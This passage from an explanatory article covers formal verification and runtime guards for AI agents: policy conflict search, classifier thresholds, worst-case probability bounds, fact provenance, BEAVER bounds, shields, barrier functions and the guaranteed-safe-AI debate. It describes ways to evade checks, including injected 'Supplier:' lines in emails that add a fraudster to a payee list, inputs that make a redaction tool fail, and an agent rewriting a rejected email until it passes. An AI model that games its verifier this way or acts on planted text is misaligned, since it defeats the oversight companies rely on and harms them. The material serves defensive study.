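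Greenlight's search for conflicts matters most for customers with many rules. LoanLogics, which sells technology for auditing mortgages, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks, according to Help Net Security. Two thousand rules form almost two million pairs, too many to compare by hand. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that the search also covers access rights that together allow an action nobody intended. For example, the invoice agent might have permission to correct entries in the supplier list, because addresses change, and to pay anyone on it. Each permission is reasonable by itself, but together they let the agent add a fraudster to the list and then pay him.

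One Greenlight feature examines an agent's past behavior and suggests rules that the company never wrote down. If the records include deliveries, and every past payment to Northgate followed one, the service might propose requiring a delivery before payment, which would have stopped invoice 1043. It might also propose a ban on Saturday payments, when the company has never made one only because the clerk doesn't work that day. A program can find both patterns, but a person has to decide which one the company meant as a rule. The patterns can also include mistakes, such as false invoices that the agent has been paying every month.

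People approve the rules before Greenlight enforces them, so the result depends on how well they understand both the business and the formulas. AWS has tried to make the formulas easier to understand. Greenlight enforces its policies at AWS's gateway for agents, among other places, and the gateway's policies are written in Cedar, a language AWS designed for people to read and machines to analyze. AWS argues that the approach depends on policies being easier to reason about than the agent's behavior. To help with the business side, Garman asked consultants at the same conference to bring their knowledge of each industry, telling them that customers "need your help" with these tools.

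Bice's own example leaves much for the customer to decide. If an airline's agents handle 100,000 booking changes a day and get 1% of them wrong, he calculated, 1,000 passengers could be stranded, so the airline should have a rule that the agent never abandons a passenger. A programmer might formalize this as "the agent may cancel a booking only if the passenger already holds another one for the same route". That rule would still let the agent move someone to a flight three days later. Adding "departing within 12 hours" fixes this on an ordinary day, but on the night of a storm, when every later flight is full, the agent can't cancel any bookings and passengers stay booked on planes that won't leave. Before Greenlight can prove anything, the airline has to decide how long a wait counts as being stranded and what the agent should do when no seat is available.

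## Checking rules when the facts are uncertain

The company's payment rules concern amounts, invoices and deliveries, which fit in a database, but other rules depend on facts that nobody has recorded. Suppose the company forbids the agent from emailing personal data, such as employees' home addresses, to outsiders. No database lists which documents contain personal data, so the verifier has to use a *classifier*, a program trained on examples that gives each document a score between 0 and 1.

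Suppose a rule forbids sending home addresses outside the company, and the verifier enforces it by refusing to send any document that a classifier scores 0.5 or more. If the classifier always gives the same document the same score, the verifier is still deterministic, and we can prove that no document with such a score leaves the company. But if a list of home addresses scores 0.2, the verifier will send it and break the rule. The proof will still be valid because it covers only the scores.

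*What Can Be Enforced?* describes an email and payments assistant with some rules that a program can check exactly, such as whether a transfer exceeds a cap or whether the user has revoked access. Other rules need a fallible judge, for example to decide whether an email contains personal data. The judge has a *miss rate* (the share of violations it passes) and a *false-alarm rate* (the share of harmless emails it flags). Raising its threshold for flagging an email reduces false alarms but increases misses. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, identifies the lowest false-alarm rate that any decision rule can achieve for a given miss rate with the same information. Combining several judges that read the same text can't beat that limit, but giving the judge more information might, for example by telling it that the document came from the personnel department.

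### Two doubtful messages

Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how applying a threshold to each score separately can fail even when every score is accurate. In their example, an agent tries to send a request to an outside service, which the policy forbids if the request depends on a sensitive message. The request draws on two earlier messages. One gives unreleased revenue figures for a project with a codename, and the other asks for a press release based on them. The classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being sensitive and the second 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5 for each message, the verifier clears both and allows the request.

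The request breaks the rule if at least one message is sensitive. If the two facts are independent, the probability of that is

1 − (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.5875

or about 0.59, so the request is more likely to break the rule than not.

The two messages come from the same conversation, though, so independence is doubtful. If the second message can be sensitive only when the first is, the probability that at least one is sensitive is 0.45. If the two are never sensitive together, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the dependence is unknown, this probability can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.70, so a verifier that has to keep the risk below 0.5 must use 0.70 and refuse.

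### The worst case over all dependences

Solko-Breslin and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general method. They write the policy in Datalog, a simple logic language, and trace how the relevant fact, such as "this outgoing file is sensitive", follows from uncertain facts about earlier files and tools. Each uncertain fact has a probability or a range of probabilities. The method then finds the highest probability of a violation under any joint distribution of the facts consistent with these probabilities.

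For the two messages, let *a* be the probability that only the first is sensitive, *b* that only the second is, *c* that both are, and *d* that neither is. The problem is to maximize *a* + *b* + *c*, where none of the four numbers is negative and

*a* + *c* = 0.45, *b* + *c* = 0.25, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* = 1

This is a *linear program*, a problem with a linear goal and linear constraints that reliable algorithms can solve. Adding the first two equations shows that *a* + *b* + *c* = 0.70 − *c*, so the maximum is 0.70, reached when *c* = 0.

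In a longer example from the paper, an agent redacts one file, merges the result with a second file and emails the merged file to a vendor. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the merged file contains sensitive text with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30. If the three events are assumed to be independent, the probability is 0.272, and a verifier that blocks at 0.30 would let the email through.

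The error can be much larger. If the agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, assuming independence gives a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But a tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, in which case the probability is still 10%.

The exact linear program needs a variable for every combination of facts. Each additional fact doubles the number of variables, so the program soon becomes too slow to solve. With 30 facts, it needs more than a billion variables. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a *relaxation*, an easier problem whose answer is never lower than the exact one. It keeps only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts, which is fewer than 500 numbers for 30 facts. Pairs are enough to express the rules because any rule can be broken into steps that combine two facts at a time.

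These numbers must satisfy conditions that hold for every real joint distribution. Some sets of numbers satisfy the conditions without belonging to any real distribution, so the relaxation searches a larger set than the exact program, and its maximum is at least as high. Like any over-approximation, it can add false refusals but never allows a request that the exact calculation would refuse.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the relaxation on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. In each run from Intercode, which consists of shell commands, they added a step that shares the run's final output with an outsider. The table gives the proportion of runs that each method blocked, among those whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit.

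| Method | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 | Limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate threshold for each fact | 71.6% | 70.2% | 93.9% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 60.0% | 70.2% | 63.6% |

The soundness proof guarantees the relaxation's 100%, so it is more informative that the relaxation blocked almost nothing else. All its refusals on Intercode were correct by the exact calculation, and at least 98.3% were on the other benchmark, ATBench. It averaged 0.2 seconds per Intercode run, compared with 1.0 for Praline, and 0.3 seconds per ATBench run, compared with 7.2. Praline was faster on a third set of tasks, about leaks in cryptographic software.

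The independent simulation's figures exaggerate the harm of assuming independence, because in this test the simulation picked each probability at random from its range, while the worst case uses the top. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave the simulation the top values too, it blocked 95.8%, 83.0% and 93.9% of the same kind of runs. Assuming independence can also cause false refusals. In a variant where the files in a run were strictly positively correlated, only 60.6% of the simulation's refusals at the 0.2 limit were correct, compared with 98.2% for the relaxation, which could take the correlation into account.

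In the agent tests, Solko-Breslin and colleagues drew the sensitivity scores and redaction failure rates at random instead of using a real classifier, and they treated the exact program's result as the right answer. The tests therefore show that the relaxation is close to the exact worst case, but they don't measure how much sensitive data it would stop in a real company. The researchers also left out runs with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact program was too slow for them.

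Long runs are the main weakness of the method. If an agent merges 100 files and each is sensitive with probability 1%, the worst case is that there is always exactly one sensitive file, which could be any of the 100. The upper bound on the probability of including a sensitive file is then 100%, and the verifier has to refuse. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that their bound can rise to 1 even when every starting probability is tiny. A better algorithm would not help, because the worst case is consistent with everything the verifier has been given. The bound can fall only if somebody supplies better probabilities or information about how the facts depend on each other.

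### Error rates from tests

Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest estimating the redaction tool's failure rate by running the tool on examples with known answers and computing a *Clopper-Pearson bound*. This is the highest failure rate that the test results do not rule out at a chosen level of confidence.

Suppose the company tries its tool on 300 documents that contain personal data, and the tool removes all of it every time. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1% this is 4.9%, so a tool with that failure rate would pass the test less than one time in 20. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%, the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. For a test without failures, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. If the tool had failed three times in 300, the observed rate would be 1%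 but the bound would be about 2.6%.

The test documents must be ones on which the tool could have failed. If only six of the 300 had contained personal data, the test would have had six trials, and the upper bound would be 39%.

A 1% bound sounds reassuring until the agent has used the tool many times. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one in 100 uses can be as high as

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

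Without assuming independence, the probability of at least one failure in 100 uses is about 99% in the worst case, where failures never coincide and their probabilities add up. It stays at 1% if the tool fails on either all 100 documents or none. To bring the worst case down to 1%, the company would need a bound of 0.01% for each use, which takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

It is hard to justify assuming that a deterministic tool's failures are independent. Such a tool either always fails on a given document or never does, so the 1% failure rate reflects the mix of documents. If the tool can't recognize Hungarian addresses and the agent spends a day on the Budapest office's files, many failures will occur that day.

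*What Can Be Enforced?* uses a related method, *conformal calibration*, to choose the classifier's threshold. Suppose the company has scores for *n* emails that contain personal data, and the verifier blocks every email that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. The verifier will miss the next such email only if its score is the lowest of all *n* + 1. If the new email is like the old ones, each is equally likely to score lowest, so the probability of a miss is at most 1/(*n* + 1). A 1% guarantee therefore requires at least 99 examples. With only 50, this method can guarantee 1% only by blocking every email. Even with enough examples, the verifier may have to block every email if one of the examples scores 0.

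### When someone chooses the inputs

Both methods assume that the documents the agent handles resemble the test documents, and an attacker can make that assumption false. Suppose the redaction tool fails only on addresses written backwards, which appear in none of the 300 test documents. The 1% bound may be correct for ordinary documents, but a fraudster who discovers the weakness can ask the agent to write every address backwards, and the tool will then fail every time.

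A bound from tests is an average over inputs, unlike the proof for the daily cap, so someone who can choose the input can look for the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore have to assume that attackers know a tool's failure rates but cannot influence when it fails. They say this could be justified if the tool receives only inputs from trusted sources, or if it is robust to the changes an attacker could make, but they leave it to others to test whether either condition holds in practice. The assumption is hard to meet for an agent that reads email from strangers.

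*What Can Be Enforced?* reaches the same conclusion by proving that calibration on ordinary data does not hold once an attacker can alter what the judge reads. A guarantee against a limited attack, such as changing a few words, requires a safety margin in the threshold, which causes more false alarms. Even without an attacker, refusals can change the inputs. An agent that rewrites a rejected email until one version passes is no longer producing the kind of emails the company tested.

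### Facts tied to their source

Facts that need no classifier can also be false if an attacker can write them into the verifier's records. Suppose the verifier builds its list of approved suppliers by extracting any text of the form "Supplier: name, account number" from the agent's tool results. A fraudster can put a line like that in an email. When the agent opens its inbox, the line appears in a tool result and the verifier adds the fraudster to the list, so a payment to the fraudster satisfies the rule "pay only approved suppliers".

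The remedy is to store each fact with its source and let a rule use the fact only if that source has authority over it. An account number should count only if it came from a query that the company's own system sent to the supplier database. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one such line in recorded runs, it defeated a check on payees in 94% of the cases the check had flagged. After they tied each fact to the lookup that produced it, the planted line never defeated the check. With nothing planted, the stricter check flagged the same attacks and harmless runs as the original, so a test without planted lines would not have revealed the difference. Neither check helps when the source is wrong, as the company's books were about Northgate's invoice 1043.

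### Bounds on the proposer itself

Probabilities can also describe the model that makes the proposals. Dantas and colleagues found only one study among their 38 that treats an agent's safety probabilistically. That study's system, ProbGuard, represents the agent as a *Markov chain*, a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another, with statistical bounds on the error. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probabilities that a language model computes as it writes.

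A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens*. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For one model, one prompt and a deterministic check on finished replies, BEAVER bounds the total probability *P* of the replies that pass. Adding up the probabilities of all passing replies is impossible because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with length. But a few likely replies often account for most of the probability, so BEAVER starts with the most probable replies and works down.

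Suppose a stranger asks the invoice agent for Harlow's account number, and the reply passes the check if it doesn't contain that number. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Step | Result | Lower bound on *P* | Upper bound on *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model on the prompt | "Sorry" 0.70, "Account" 0.20, other openings 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Run it on "Sorry" | The reply ends there 0.63, continues 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
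| Check the reply "Sorry" | Passes | 0.63 | 1 |
| Run the model on "Account" | "4471" follows 0.16, something else 0.04 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Run it on "Account 4471" | The reply ends there 0.15, continues 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Check the reply "Account 4471" | Fails | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the replies that have passed so far. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed. The gap between them, here 0.22, is the probability of the beginnings of replies that BEAVER has not yet followed to an end. Each check moves one bound inward and neither can move back, so the bounds are correct whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other search can resolve everything above a given probability with fewer runs of the model.

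If the company calls a prompt risky when *P* is below 0.9, the search can stop after the last row, since *P* is at most 0.85. A prompt is safe once the lower bound reaches 0.9. If the budget runs out while 0.9 still lies between the bounds, the search has not determined whether the prompt is risky.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on prompts that invite them to leak email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. They compared BEAVER with a sampling method that draws replies at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky. Random draws keep producing the same few likely replies, and repeats add nothing to the total. In an earlier version of the experiments, BEAVER found 25.0% of the insecure-code prompts risky on average across six models, compared with 8.8% for sampling with ten times the budget.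 The two methods did equally well on the email task, where replies had at most 16 tokens.

A low count of risky prompts is not evidence of safety. Llama-3.2-3B looked like one of the safest models in the earlier experiments, but BEAVER nearly always used up its budget on that model without reaching tight bounds. The replies in those experiments were also at most 48 tokens long. An agent's plan can run to thousands of tokens, which spreads the probability over so many possible plans that this kind of search may resolve very little of it.

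Each bound holds exactly, but only for one prompt and one set of model weights. Changing a word in the prompt or retraining the model changes the token probabilities. An agent's prompt includes whatever it has just read, so each new email creates a prompt for which nobody has computed a bound. Computing a bound also requires the model's full token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't reveal. *P* is the probability of passing the check, even if the check is inaccurate. For toxicity, the check in the earlier experiments was a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, so those bounds apply to the classifier's verdicts, not to actual toxicity.

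If a verifier applies the same check to every reply before it goes out, no failing reply gets through, whatever *P* is. The bounds then estimate how often the verifier would refuse a first attempt, which in the example is between 15% and 37% of the time. Bounds on the model are more useful where no verifier will be present, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone can remove the filters around it.

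Wadhwa and colleagues draw prompts at random and apply the Clopper-Pearson method to the results to generalize beyond a single prompt. In the earlier experiments, they placed each of 50 randomly chosen manipulative texts before the same request for an email address, and BEAVER certified 29 of the 50 prompts as risky for Llama-3.2-3B. With 95% confidence, between 43% and 72% of all such texts would get the same result. The newer version reports that at least 42% of manipulative contexts were risky for every model and task. These percentages apply to a particular collection of texts, and an attacker needs only one text that works.

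## Predicting consequences beyond the next step

The rules for the invoice agent check a proposed payment against the present state and the past, but some harm only shows up later. Suppose the company has $5,000 in the bank on Monday, owes $3,000 in wages on Friday and expects no income before then. On Monday the agent proposes to pay Northgate $2,400 for an open invoice. The payment breaks no rule, but it leaves only $2,600, and nothing the agent can propose during the week will get the staff paid in full. To protect the wages, the verifier has to predict the shortfall and reject the payment on Monday, four days before the wages are due.

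### A vehicle and a wall

The same problem is easier to calculate for a vehicle that is 10 m from a wall, travels at 8 m/s, and can slow by 5 m/s every second. A vehicle with speed *v* and deceleration *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop, which here is 64/10, or 6.4 m.

The driving software makes a decision every half second, and it now proposes to hold the vehicle's speed with a wall 10 m away. In the next half second the vehicle would cover 4 m and hit nothing, so a verifier that only checks whether the next state is a collision would accept. But the vehicle would then be 6 m from the wall and need 6.4 m to stop, so even with full braking it would hit the wall at 2 m/s. The verifier must therefore reject the proposal to hold speed at 10 m.

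A stronger rule achieves this. Let *d* be the distance to the wall and *h* the distance the vehicle would have to spare if it braked now:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

At the start *h* is 3.6 m. Holding the speed for half a second would reduce it to −0.4 m. The verifier accepts a proposal only if *h* stays at 0 or more until the next decision, and otherwise it applies full braking. Under full braking *h* doesn't change, because every metre the vehicle covers reduces both *d* and the remaining stopping distance by one metre. So *h* never becomes negative, whatever the software proposes, and the vehicle never hits the wall. This is a proof by induction, like the one for the daily cap.

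If the verifier rejects a payment, the money stays where it is, but a vehicle keeps moving after the verifier rejects a proposal to hold its speed. The verifier therefore needs its own action to replace the rejected one.

### States with a way out

The states with *h* ≥ 0 are an example of a *safe set*, a set of states from which a safe continuation always exists. A set *K* is safe in this sense if it meets two conditions:

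- No state in *K* is itself a violation.
- In every state in *K*, at least one action is available whose possible results all lie in *K*.

The second condition refers to "possible results" because the same action can have several, for example when the road may be wet. If the system starts in *K* and the verifier accepts an action only if all its possible results lie in *K*, the system will stay in *K* forever. There will also always be an acceptable action, which an ordinary list of rules doesn't guarantee.

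If the number of states is finite, a program can find the largest safe set by working backwards. It starts with every state that isn't a violation, removes the states in which every action might lead to a violation or to a removed state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. For example, suppose a simplified vehicle moves along a row of squares towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most one square per step, and then it moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if that speed is greater than the number of free squares in front of the wall.

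| Speed | Free squares removed in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Safe from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | none | none | 1 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 2 | none | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 5 | 6 |

At speed 4 with five free squares, the vehicle can brake to 3 and then to 2, but it crashes on the third step. A verifier that checked only two steps ahead would allow that state. The backward calculation is not limited to a fixed number of steps, because it continues until another round would change nothing.

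This method becomes impractical as the number of states grows. A system described by ten quantities with 100 possible values each has 10^20 states, far too many to list. Sometimes a person can write down the safe set directly instead. For the wages, the safe states are those in which the balance covers all the wages due before the next income, and the verifier can check that with one comparison.

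### Shields and fallback controllers

In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues applied the backward calculation to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program has to make mistakes to learn, but some mistakes could destroy the equipment. The researchers put a *shield* between the program and its environment. In one version, the shield gives the program a list of safe actions to choose from. In the other, the program chooses freely and the shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

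The shield is computed by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. A state is winning if, from there, the shield can prevent violations forever, however the environment behaves. The shield allows the learner any action that keeps it in a winning state. Computing the shield requires a model of only the part of the environment that matters for safety. For a water tank, the model needs to include how fast water can flow in and out, but not what the water is for or what reward the learner gets. As with the other verifiers, the guarantee holds for any learner, provided that the model leaves out nothing the environment could do.

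Engineers had already been using a similar idea for decades. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller with good performance runs the system most of the time, and a simple controller that people can analyze completely serves as a backup. A switch hands control to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup couldn't recover, so nobody has to prove anything about the complicated controller.

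A newer variant, black-box Simplex, makes this check while the system runs. At each step it calculates the result of taking the proposed action and then following the fallback plan. If the result is safe, it accepts the action and stores the plan; otherwise it carries out the plan stored at the previous step. This avoids listing states, but it makes the safe set depend on how good the fallback is. If the fallback brakes at only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 10.7 m to stop from 8 m/s, so at 10 m from the wall it is already outside the safe set, although harder braking would still save it. A good verifier with this fallback would have slowed the vehicle sooner, making the journey slower.

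Refusing is a good fallback for most payments, but some software tasks, like driving, can't safely be stopped partway. If an agent stops halfway through moving a customer database to a new server, each server holds half the customers. The verifier therefore needs a tested way to reverse the move before it lets the agent begin.

### Barrier functions

The spare distance *h* can also control how the vehicle approaches the limit. With the rule *h* ≥ 0 alone, the software may hold 8 m/s for another 0.45 seconds and then has to brake as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* is a function like *h* that is at least 0 only in safe states, together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

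d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a constant that the designer chooses. The closer *h* gets to 0, the more slowly it may fall, and so it never gets below 0. For the vehicle, if *u* is the acceleration, the condition becomes

*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

With *α* = 1 per second, *h* = 3.6 m and *v* = 8 m/s, the right side is −2.75 m/s². The vehicle has to start braking now, but at only about half its full force. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so there is always an acceptable action. A typical controller of this kind changes the proposed acceleration by the smallest amount that satisfies the inequality. The proof assumes the controller acts continuously, so one that acts every half second needs an additional margin.

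Checking the inequality takes almost no time, even for systems with far too many states to list. Finding a suitable *h* is the difficult part. For a vehicle and a wall, it comes from a school physics formula, but nobody can write one down by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme on mathematical guarantees, therefore calls for AI to search for such functions. Researchers can train a neural network to represent *h*, then use a small trusted program to check that it meets the conditions everywhere. This is also a propose-and-check system, but with a proof instead of a payment. If the network proposes a bad function, the checker rejects it and only computing time is lost.

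### Checking a language model's own choices

A shield limits what a proposer can do. If the environment is small enough, a program can instead calculate how the proposer would behave without one. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, did this for five small open models in three simple games. They described each game as a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Their tool chooses an action in state *s* as follows:

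*π*(*s*) = *O*(*f*(*I*(*s*)))

The function *I* turns the state into a prompt, *f* is the language model, and *O* extracts an action from the model's reply. Starting from the first state, the tool prompts the model for an action, adds all the states that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. It leaves out states that the model's choices never lead to. Storm, an existing program, then calculates the exact probability that something bad ever happens. The last row of the table gives results for agents that Gross and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning.

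| Player | Taxi runs out of fuel | Player falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained agents | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the ice game, the player has to cross a grid of 16 squares with four holes. The player moves in the chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. Mistral never falls into a hole, but it can reach only four squares. The goal is six moves away, so it never gets there. Mistral probably answers UP every time and slides back and forth along the top edge.

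A shield that tolerated no risk would make every player do the same. It would work backwards from the holes and rule out every square from which the player might be forced into one. Apart from the goal, that leaves only the top row, where UP is the only safe move. An agent can try to cross only by accepting some risk of falling, which for the trained agent is 18%.

A different kind of certificate lets a verifier accept a limited risk. Suppose a function *V* is never negative, is at least 1 in every harmful state, and has an expected value that no accepted action can increase. If *V* is 0.01 at the start, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 1%. If that probability were 2%, the expected value of *V* would eventually have to be at least 0.02, but it starts at 0.01 and cannot rise. Such functions, called supermartingales, are among the certificates that Ammann wants AI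 to find.

The results of Gross and colleagues are exact, but like BEAVER's bounds they apply only to a particular model and prompt, and they also depend on a fixed random seed. The players have no memory, so they always give the same answer in the same position, which isn't true of an agent that reads email. The calculation is also slow, taking more than four hours for 17 states in the ice game with DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. A current model might play much better than these very small ones, but the calculation would still need a complete description of the game.

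### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach from grids and vehicles to powerful AI in general. It describes a family of systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the AI's behavior meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

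Unlike a payment cap, this approach needs a world model. The claim that *T* never exceeds 5,000 is about the verifier's own records and holds whatever happens outside them. Proving that nobody comes to harm requires a model of what happens after the output leaves the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues require that model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects.

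Dalrymple and colleagues rank each part by how much safety it could provide. The lowest ranks for world models are no model and a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Causal models that experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, from no guarantee through various forms of testing to a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only the top three levels strong enough, and all three give some definite bound on what the verifier might have missed.

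They do not claim certainty about the real world. In a simple example, the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model. The probability that it does so in reality is then at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*

With *ε* = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 37%. The calculation is the same as for Garman's imagined agent, but *ε* is now the error rate of the model of the world instead of the agent's. The formula holds only if the risk of an error stays below *ε* at each step, given that the model has been right so far. If *ε* is only the average risk at each step, the probabilities of error can add up, as they could for the redaction tool, and the lower bound falls to 0.

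Someone also has to find out what *ε* is. A brake manufacturer can measure it on thousands of stops, but there may be no comparable series of trials for a model of how a new medicine affects the body, or of how markets react to a machine that trades faster than people can follow. The paper's examples vary in the same way. They include translating a program from one language to another, where the world model is mostly a list of permitted inputs and possible attacks, and medical diagnosis, where it is "a model of the human body".

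### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson argues that guarantees about the physical world need models that don't exist. Engineers have good rules for circuits and bridges, but nobody has anything close to a complete set of rules for biology or for how a society behaves. Physicists' equations cover practically everything on Earth, which is one answer to Dickson, but nobody can derive from them whether a molecule is poisonous. Dalrymple and colleagues concede this in a footnote, explaining that toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply.

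Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects more generally that the three-part design moves the problem instead of solving it. He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs, and he likes formal verification. But he thinks people can't trust the proof until they have been convinced that the world model matches the world, and he would rather researchers spent that effort directly on what could go wrong and why. His example is a proposal to have DNA synthesis machines prove that each order is safe for humans, which he says would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

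He also considers it hopeless to prove useful things about the billions of numbers inside a language model. That may be right, but it doesn't affect a system that checks only the model's outputs. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, has answered that the model can run any calculation as long as it must supply a proof with its solution. The defenders have the stronger argument here, because checking that proof doesn't require knowing how the model works, just as the proof for the daily cap doesn't refer to the agent.

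### How far the replies go

Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds that a world model has to be sound but needn't be precise. For example, it can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people this way, with a set of possible behaviors for each person and a proof that covers all of them.

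This is logically valid, but it can force the vehicle to drive very slowly. Suppose the model allows any pedestrian to step off the pavement at 2 m/s, at any moment, and the specification requires the vehicle to have stopped before anyone steps in front of it. A pedestrian who stands 1 m from the vehicle's path can be in it after half a second. With brakes of 5 m/s², the vehicle can stop in that time only from 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h, which makes it useless on a busy street. A less cautious model of pedestrians would let it drive faster, but then somebody has to justify the claim that people don't suddenly step into the road.

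For the DNA machines, Ammann sketches a similar approach. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, a checker would compare every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. The machine may make the virus if no pair could let it into a cell. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The approach answers part of Dickson's objection because it doesn't require simulating a whole body. But it requires a complete list of surface proteins and reliable predictions of how they interact with the virus's proteins, and it doesn't cover poisons that do damage without entering a cell. Ammann says the plan is beyond current capabilities.

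Omohundro's reply to the same example is more modest and more convincing. He says he meant that a biosafety board, not the machine, would decide which DNA is safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This is possible because the verifier only has to compare two strings of letters. But as with the company's list of approved suppliers, the proof doesn't show that the list is right. If the board approves two fragments that are harmless separately, the proof doesn't stop anyone from joining them.

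The defenders largely concede the point about society. Ammann doesn't expect the approach to work for chatbots, since nobody can formally specify what is safe to say, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She proposes it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds has complained that advocates cite such narrow domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications can add up, and that a rogue AI could do less damage if the power grid had provably secure controls. This is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a general AI that talks to people, and Ammann doesn't claim that it does.

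Another reply is that a guarantee doesn't have to be certain to be useful. It can be a bound on the probability of harm, which is easier to establish for a short period. An operator could verify an AI one hour at a time, and switch it to a safe mode if the proof for the next hour doesn't arrive in time. This answers the objection that the world is too unpredictable for long-range proofs, but not Hatfield-Dodds's main objection, because even a bound for one hour depends on how good the model is.

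The defenders answer that with *runtime monitoring*. A separate program compares what happens with what the world model allows, and switches to a backup system if the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh. The guarantee is that the system is safe if the model is right, and the monitor tests whether the model is right.

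A more serious weakness of monitoring is that it can detect an error in the world model too late. Suppose the model assumes that the vehicle's brakes always manage at least 4 m/s². The vehicle then needs 8 m to stop, so the verifier lets it hold its speed until it is 8 m from the wall. When it brakes there, the monitor measures only 2.5 m/s² because the road is icy. The monitor has correctly detected the error, but the vehicle now needs 12.8 m to stop, and no backup system can provide the extra distance. To prevent a collision, the warning had to come while the vehicle was still more than 12.8 m from the wall.

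Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the backup system its own world model, with weaker assumptions, and a shorter specification. If the backup has to prevent the collision even on ice, the verifier must always keep the vehicle far enough away to brake on ice, even in summer, so the main model's stronger assumptions bring no benefit. The arrangement helps only when the backup can guarantee less. For example, it might guarantee only that the vehicle steers away from people, even if that damages the bumper.

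The paper also offers two arguments against the idea that good enough world models are impossible. The first is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that building a formal model at least means writing them down where others can check them. This is true, and probably the best reason to build such models. But Hatfield-Dodds's alternative of listing threats and examining them also puts assumptions in writing, and it takes much less work.

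A verifier needs a world model that covers every plan, including ones that exploit something nobody has thought of, while an AI needs to predict the results of only one working plan to cause harm. The verifier's task is therefore harder, which weakens the second argument, that an AI can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that succeed, so accurate world models must be possible. An AI that predicts the world well may also do so in a way that no person can audit.

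### The programme in late 2026

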